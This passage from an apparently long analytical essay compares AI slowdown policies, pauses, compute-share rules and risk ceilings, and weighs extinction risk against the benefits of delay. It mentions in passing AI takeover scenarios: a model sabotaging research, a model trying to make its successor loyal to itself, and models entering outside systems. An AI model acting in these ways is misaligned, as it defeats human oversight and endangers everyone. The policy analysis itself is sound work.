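| No pause | – | 75% |
| All computing power serves customers | 0.5 | 56% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 1 | 39% |
| Computing power from capability research moves to safety | 2.16 | 14% |
| All computing power goes to safety | 2.74 | 8% |

Every pause lasts one year, but the risk afterwards ranges from 8% to 56%. Counting the danger during the pause would add about one percentage point to each of these figures. If the company spent the pause serving customers, it would need more than four years to learn as much as it could in one year by moving its research computing to safety work.

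Even the 19-point reduction in risk from a customers-only pause comes from learning, because the company can still study the models it has already released. If only a tenth of ordinary safety learning could continue, instead of half, the pause would leave a 71% risk. If no learning continued, the pause would not reduce the risk here.

### Time and effort separately

At full speed in Gan's scenario, capability research gets 50% of computing power, safety gets 5% and customers get the rest. A company could raise safety's share to 25% by taking computing power from customers, which would cause no delay. It could also cut capability research to 7.7%, which would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to 30.

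| | Safety gets 5% | Safety gets 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month takeoff | 75% | 46% |
| 30-month takeoff | 47% | 16% |

The 47% does not appear in Gan's paper but follows from its equations. In this example, extra time and extra effort help almost equally. Each alone lowers the risk by 28 or 29 percentage points, and both together lower it by 59. They also reinforce each other. Extra effort alone cuts the total hazard by 56%, and extra time alone cuts it by 54%. Two independent cuts of that size would remove 80% of the hazard, but the combination removes 87% because the larger safety programme has an extra year to work.

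Safety knowledge is the speed of learning multiplied by the time, so doubling either has the same effect on the amount learned. Doubling the speed is harder, though, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Giving safety research twice the computing power speeds up learning by only 21%. If a racing company turned away every customer and gave safety the 50% of computing power that it wasn't using for capability, the risk would still be about 29% on Gan's equations.

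A company that devotes 5% of its computing power to safety could therefore greatly reduce the risk without slowing down. Getting the risk down to a few per cent would also take time, at least if the full-speed risk is near 75%. These conclusions depend on the assumed returns to computing power, which nobody has measured. If more effort led to proportionally faster learning, time would matter less.

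### Six rules compared

Gan compares six rules that a government might impose. He adjusts five of them so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. The sixth causes no delay. The last column shows the risk if a month of safety research achieves only a quarter as much, with each rule readjusted and the full-speed risk still at 75%.

| Rule | Delay | Risk at the fitted rate | Risk at a quarter of that rate |
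|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 12 months | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with capability computing moved to safety | 12 months | 20% | 54% |
| Minimum share for safety only | None | 46% | 68% |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12 months | 63% | 69% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 12 months | 65% | Over 99% |
| AI research only with older models | 12 months | 68% | 87% |

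The rule that causes no delay beats three of the rules that cost a year. (The customers-only pause does worse here than in the earlier table because the company resumes at full tilt with more computing power than before. After a 12-month pause at the start, it would finish takeoff only about five months late.)

Ceilings and older-model rules do badly because they slow companies down late in takeoff, when the existing models are already dangerous. If safety research is weak, companies spend many extra months with those models and learn little. When research achieves nothing, the older-model rule raises the risk by about 17 percentage points, and even the minimum shares for customers and safety raise it by five.

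If a government limits how companies use computing power, it can predict when each level of capability will arrive, but not how dangerous that level will be. If it instead caps the risk in any month, the arrival dates depend on how productive safety research is.

Gan tries ten versions of the safety technology, and the ceiling's results vary widely. If safety research becomes more productive as computing power grows, the ceiling is the best of the six rules and leaves a risk of about 1%. But if a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advances capability, the risk under the ceiling is about 99%. Minimum shares for customers and safety lower the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points, so a government that doesn't know which version is closest to the truth has good reason to prefer them.

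The comparison is unfair to risk ceilings because Gan's company slows down only enough to stay under the limit. With learn-then-replay, it could keep to the same ceiling at a total risk of about 2% instead of 65%. Both approaches use the same year, so the difference comes from how competently the company complies.

### Limits on computing power and on older models

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors with the same access as an employee could check the customers' share, but they would have to watch for ways around the rule. A company could have an outside firm produce training data with its models and then buy the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' use. Companies would have to agree to do neither.

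The safety share is harder to check because most research mixes safety and capability work. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used computing power reserved for safety to improve capability would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, full publication might stop researchers from using secret production code in their experiments, which would make the results less relevant to real models. The project would start with a safety share of about 5%, adjust the rules until they worked, and only then raise the share to 25%.

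Another option is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public would also get each model before the company used it to build the next one, so society would have more warning. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research might accept the rule because, if they are right, companies would lose very little by following it.

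Gan's 68% isn't enough to judge whether the older-model rule is a good one, because his model leaves out sabotage and public warning, two of the best arguments for the rule.

### Pace as a stand-in for risk

The AI Futures Project calls pace an "imperfect proxy" for what matters, which is reaching a good future without an existential catastrophe. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should withdraw the model and wait until it has a good fix. A limit on computing power gives the company no particular reason to do this.

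A limit on assessed risk gives a company a reason to withdraw a risky model, because doing so lowers its assessed risk. The company would also have a reason to decide in advance who can withdraw a model, and to prepare for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. If it had strong evidence of safety, it could go faster, which a fixed speed limit wouldn't allow. Researchers would then have more time with capable AIs that could help with alignment.

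The project considers a well-run limit on risk the best option, but has several doubts about whether anyone could run it well:

- The assessors would have to estimate the risk accurately. METR's existing reports on AI companies contain no numerical estimates of risk.
- Companies would press the assessors to say that their AIs were safe.
- Assessing one short period at a time might neglect research that pays off much later, and the danger that someone will steal the models.
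- A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power would apply to every company equally, and it would be easier to catch an official who ignored a violation.

It is also unclear what the assessors should count as an irreversible takeover. A billion deaths would be unmistakable, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

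The project would therefore begin with simpler rules and introduce limits on risk after more preparation. Pace is only a rough proxy for risk, but this order seems sensible because auditors can measure computing power today, and nobody has shown that they can measure the monthly chance of a takeover.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to treating slower capability growth as the main defence. They think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake as its chief executives by assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still needs years of clinical trials.

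Instead, they propose a wide range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand accidents and attacks, to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that works even when developers fail to align a model or to keep it from people who would misuse it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that people have concrete plans for building and aligning AI but say very little about preparing society for it.

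This outlook goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet without implying that its effects would be small. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

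Resilience could lower the risk at any pace. If better defences halved the hazard at every moment in Gan's scenario, the risk at full speed would fall from 75% to 50%. Adding a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research would lower it to 23%. The pause would then remove 27 percentage points of risk, compared with 35 without the better defences, so resilience would replace some of the benefit of slowing down but not most of it.

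Many defences also take time to build. Governments can start now on secure software and faster vaccine production, and should whatever the pace of AI. But if takeoff lasts 18 months, they may not finish before they need the protection. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and offices gives them more time only if the danger spreads in the same way. The incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that it will, because some of the models that entered outside systems were unreleased research models.

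Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", but they object to people who make the status quo a goal in itself. Resilience is a much stronger alternative to a slowdown for someone who mainly fears misuse of widely available models than for someone who mainly fears a takeover that begins inside a company.

### If the difficulty of alignment decides the outcome

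Perhaps alignment is so easy that companies will manage it in a race, or so hard that ten extra years won't be enough. Pace would then make no difference. Suppose that alignment needs $D$ years of work, that a race allows $T_1$ years and that a slowdown allows $T_2$. If the developers succeed whenever they have enough time, the slowdown lowers the risk by

$$P(T_1 < D \le T_2),$$

which is the chance that the problem is too hard for the race but not for the slowdown.

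A hypothetical forecaster, Carla, thinks there is a 45% chance that one year is enough to solve alignment, a 10% chance that it takes between one and ten years, and a 45% chance that it takes longer. For her, slowing takeoff from one year to ten reduces the risk by only 10 percentage points. If she moved a total of 30 points from the two extremes to the one-to-ten-year range, the same slowdown would reduce it by 40. She can favour a slowdown without knowing how hard alignment is, but only if she thinks moderate difficulty is fairly likely.

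Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the pessimistic extreme. If they are right, a delay of a year or two would achieve almost nothing. But unless no amount of time would be enough, that is a reason to delay much longer, and pace still matters.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a more hopeful view in his 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He saw a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover even with very little extra effort. He therefore preferred to speak of a playbook, in which every useful measure improves the odds, rather than a plan that needs several unlikely things to go right. But a nontrivial chance of success could still leave a large risk, and Karnofsky was arguing for more effort.

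Lifland's figures imply a view in between. If the formula above explained them completely, his 75% for a race and 28% for Plan A would mean a 25% chance that a race allows enough time, a 47% chance that only Plan A does, and a 28% chance that neither does. But Plan A also includes more effort and better government than a race, so some of the 47% is due to those differences rather than to the extra time.

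Gan's comparison supports the same conclusion. A pause that moves capability computing to safety lowers risk by 55 points at the fitted rate of learning, by 35 if research is half as productive, and by 21 if it is a quarter as productive. Each month of the pause reduces risk less when alignment is harder, but in this model the months stop being useful for learning only if research achieves nothing.

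### Who builds it

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* lists four kinds of helpful work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful, careful AI projects. Karnofsky acknowledged that the last was highly controversial and that many of his readers assumed it did more harm than good. A careful company might make fewer mistakes in the same amount of time, but it might also make its competitors hurry.

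One careful company can't do much about the others' mistakes. If three companies contributed equally to the 75% risk in the AI Futures Project's example, making one of them perfectly safe would lower the total only to 60%, and making two perfectly safe would lower it to 37%. A careful company makes a much larger difference if it develops advanced AI first and can then prevent the others from causing a catastrophe, but that requires it to stay ahead while taking precautions.

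How many precautions a careful company can take depends on its lead. It could pause for the whole lead at the start of takeoff and move its computing from capabilities work to safety work. At Gan's fitted rate, doing so with a two-month lead would remove about 31% of the later hazard from its own models, and with a nine-month lead about 81%. A careless company with a nine-month lead might use the time to serve its customers and remove only about 32%, which would leave roughly the same risk as a careful company with two months.

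## Whether the lower extinction risk is worth the delay

Someone can agree that a stop would be far safer than a race and still oppose it, because a stop also delays whatever good advanced AI would do. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom asks what would be best for the people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too unless medicine improves radically. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, where refusing the operation is also dangerous, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Kokotajlo and others have used.

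### A break-even risk of 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

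$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The threshold is this high because a successful launch multiplies remaining life by 35. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that it could be "highly misleading" to say that the model makes a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise. It leaves out who gets the benefits, whether people value their thousandth year as much as their next one, and the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

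One reader pointed out that the same formula would justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. Most people would find that horrifying, although it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the formula gives both outcomes the same value.

### How long to wait

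The next model allows for delay. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate now and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful launch. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today and $r$ the rate at which safety research lowers it. Expected remaining life, if the launch comes after $t$ years, is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that waiting longer is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

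$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $p^*$ is about 19%. Binder's similar formula gives about 1%, because he counts only the chance of extinction during the wait, whereas Bostrom counts ordinary deaths.

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if research removes 1% of the risk a year, to wait 9.4 years if it removes 10%, and to wait 1.7 years if it removes 90%. When research is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the delay, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough to remove most of the risk.

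The table gives the best delay when research removes 10% of the risk a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
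| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future benefits lengthens the best wait, because most of the benefit from AI is centuries of life in the distant future. If AI would also improve the quality of life, the best wait is shorter, because each year of delay also postpones that improvement.

The constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. People have 40 years left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of that time. With a death rate of 0.75%, $p^*$ falls from 19% to 6%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even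 so, someone who cares only about existing people has a much stronger reason to wait than Bostrom's basic table implies.

Bostrom's advice to move fast to AGI and then pause briefly depends on his expectation that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and research removes 10% of it each year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause after AGI arrives is less than four months, which would leave a risk of about 8%. If people could build AGI immediately, he finds it better to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would then come four years earlier than in the first case, but at a higher risk of about 10%.

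Hurrying by those four years would prevent about 250 million ordinary deaths, while the extra two percentage points of extinction risk would cause about 180 million deaths on average. The comparison favors hurrying fairly narrowly, but it leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet.

### The old, the ill and the young

Some people would gain more from an early launch than others. The table shows $p^*$ for several death rates, again assuming that research removes 10% of the risk each year.

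| Person | Yearly death rate | Waiting helps while AI risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | About 0% |
| World average today | 0.75% | 6% |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% |
| Someone aged about 80 | 5% | 32% |
| Someone with a terminal illness | 50% | 82% |

A healthy 20-year-old gains no extra life from hurrying AI development this year, because the new medicine would only keep their death rate where it already is. A dying patient may have nothing to lose by hurrying. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people also have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour developing AI earlier.

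Some people think a life of about 70 years is complete and more years add little. On that view, the old gain little from an early launch while the young could lose most of their lives, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom suspects this view comes from the poor health and loneliness of old age today. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

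In his argument for the poor, he assumes that they would get the treatment. One reader objected that the rich might keep it. If only 1% of survivors received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the break-even risk would drop from 97% to 25%. Even that average is misleading, because the other 99% would be taking the risk for no extra life.

Other readers asked why the paper gives no probability that medicine will defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity research, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a longer delay. But he thinks progress so far has been slow and the social obstacles to freezing people are formidable.

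### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is hard to believe that most people would accept a risk close to 97%.

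Häggström also wants informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, since a surgeon needs consent even when only the patient's life is at risk, and superintelligence could kill everyone.

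Bostrom answered a similar objection from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit by pointing out that patients also need someone to explain the trade-offs before they decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result. A stop also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including dying patients who would accept the risk, but a majority vote could at least decide whether to stop or go ahead.

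Kulveit and Häggström both expect people to quote the paper in support of racing, while its defenders answer criticism by pointing to its caveats. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He has also said that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, and that he regards it as one part of a more complicated view.

### Future generations

In earlier work, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. About 62 million people die each year, so on that valuation a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only that much.

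Even limited concern for future generations can change the answer. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Expected life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Another reader pointed out that any earlier generation could have used Bostrom's reasoning to risk all its descendants for a small chance of immortality.

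Supporters of a pause sometimes make the case as an expected-value calculation. In one version, superintelligence built by 2034 has a 50% chance of going well, and waiting until 2100 raises this to 70%. If a good outcome has a value of $V$ and the 66 years of delay lose 1% of it, then

$$0.5\,V \quad \text{compares with} \quad 0.7 \times 0.99\,V \approx 0.69\,V.$$

The extra 20 percentage points are an assumption, but waiting would still be better if it raised the chance of success by just over half a point. Including the background risk over the 66 years, which Ord's estimates imply is about 0.08% a year, raises the required gain to about three points.

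Whether delay lowers the risk at all matters much more. If an overhang or a careless rival pushed the chance of success below 50%, the same calculation would favour building at once.

The calculation also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. With the same 50% and 70% chances of avoiding extinction, existing people in Bostrom's basic model live an expected 700 more years if the launch comes in 2034 and about 220 if it comes 66 years later, because four fifths of them die during the wait.

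How much people care about later generations is uncertain. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. A critic replied that nearly any politician would consider worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive stayed happy. Both are probably right, since people can care about humanity's survival without valuing each possible descendant as highly as a neighbour.

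### What economists would accept, or pay

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The risk worth accepting depends mostly on how much extra income still improves well-being as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, Jones finds that even a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. Under more cautious assumptions, where money can buy only so much well-being, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less.

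This result changes if AI also halves death rates. A risk of about 25% could then be worth taking, even on cautious assumptions. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for accepting a large risk is much stronger if AI will help people live longer than if it will only make them rich.

Jones later asked how much people should pay to reduce the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

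Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years and that spending could remove up to half of this risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output a year.

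The best amount to spend on safety varies widely with the assumptions. It averages 8.1% of output across 10 million simulations that ignore future generations, but it is zero in a third of them, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model covers spending on safety, not delay, but the $100,000 value of removing one percentage point of extinction risk applies to both. A slowdown that removed one point would be worth more than a year's income to the average American, before subtracting the value of any medical advances it delayed.

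### Disagreements about risk and about whose interests count

The table compares building at full speed with a ten-year delay, using Bostrom's generous assumption that safe superintelligence would soon end most deaths. During the delay, 0.75% of people die each year, and humanity as a whole faces Ord's background risk. The AI risks come from the earlier comparison of a ten-year stop with background dangers.

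| Extinction risk from AI: full speed, then after the delay | Chance that a person now alive benefits: full speed | With the delay | Chance that humanity survives: full speed | With the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19%, 7% | 81.0% | 86.3% | 81.0% | 92.3% |
| 10%, 5% | 90.0% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| 5%, 4% | 95.0% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 0.38%, 0% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The 19% and 7% based on Lifland's estimates imply that the delay is better for both existing people and humanity's survival, while the superforecasters' 0.38% implies that it is worse for both. People who accept these different estimates can therefore disagree about a delay even if they agree about ethics, and better evidence about AI could settle their disagreement.

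If a delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, evidence about AI isn't enough to decide whether the delay is worthwhile. The average person now alive does slightly better without it, but humanity is more likely to survive with it. Two people who accept both numbers can still disagree because one gives much more weight to people who haven't been born. Häggström raises the separate issue of consent, and would want the world to agree before anyone took even a 1% risk on its behalf.
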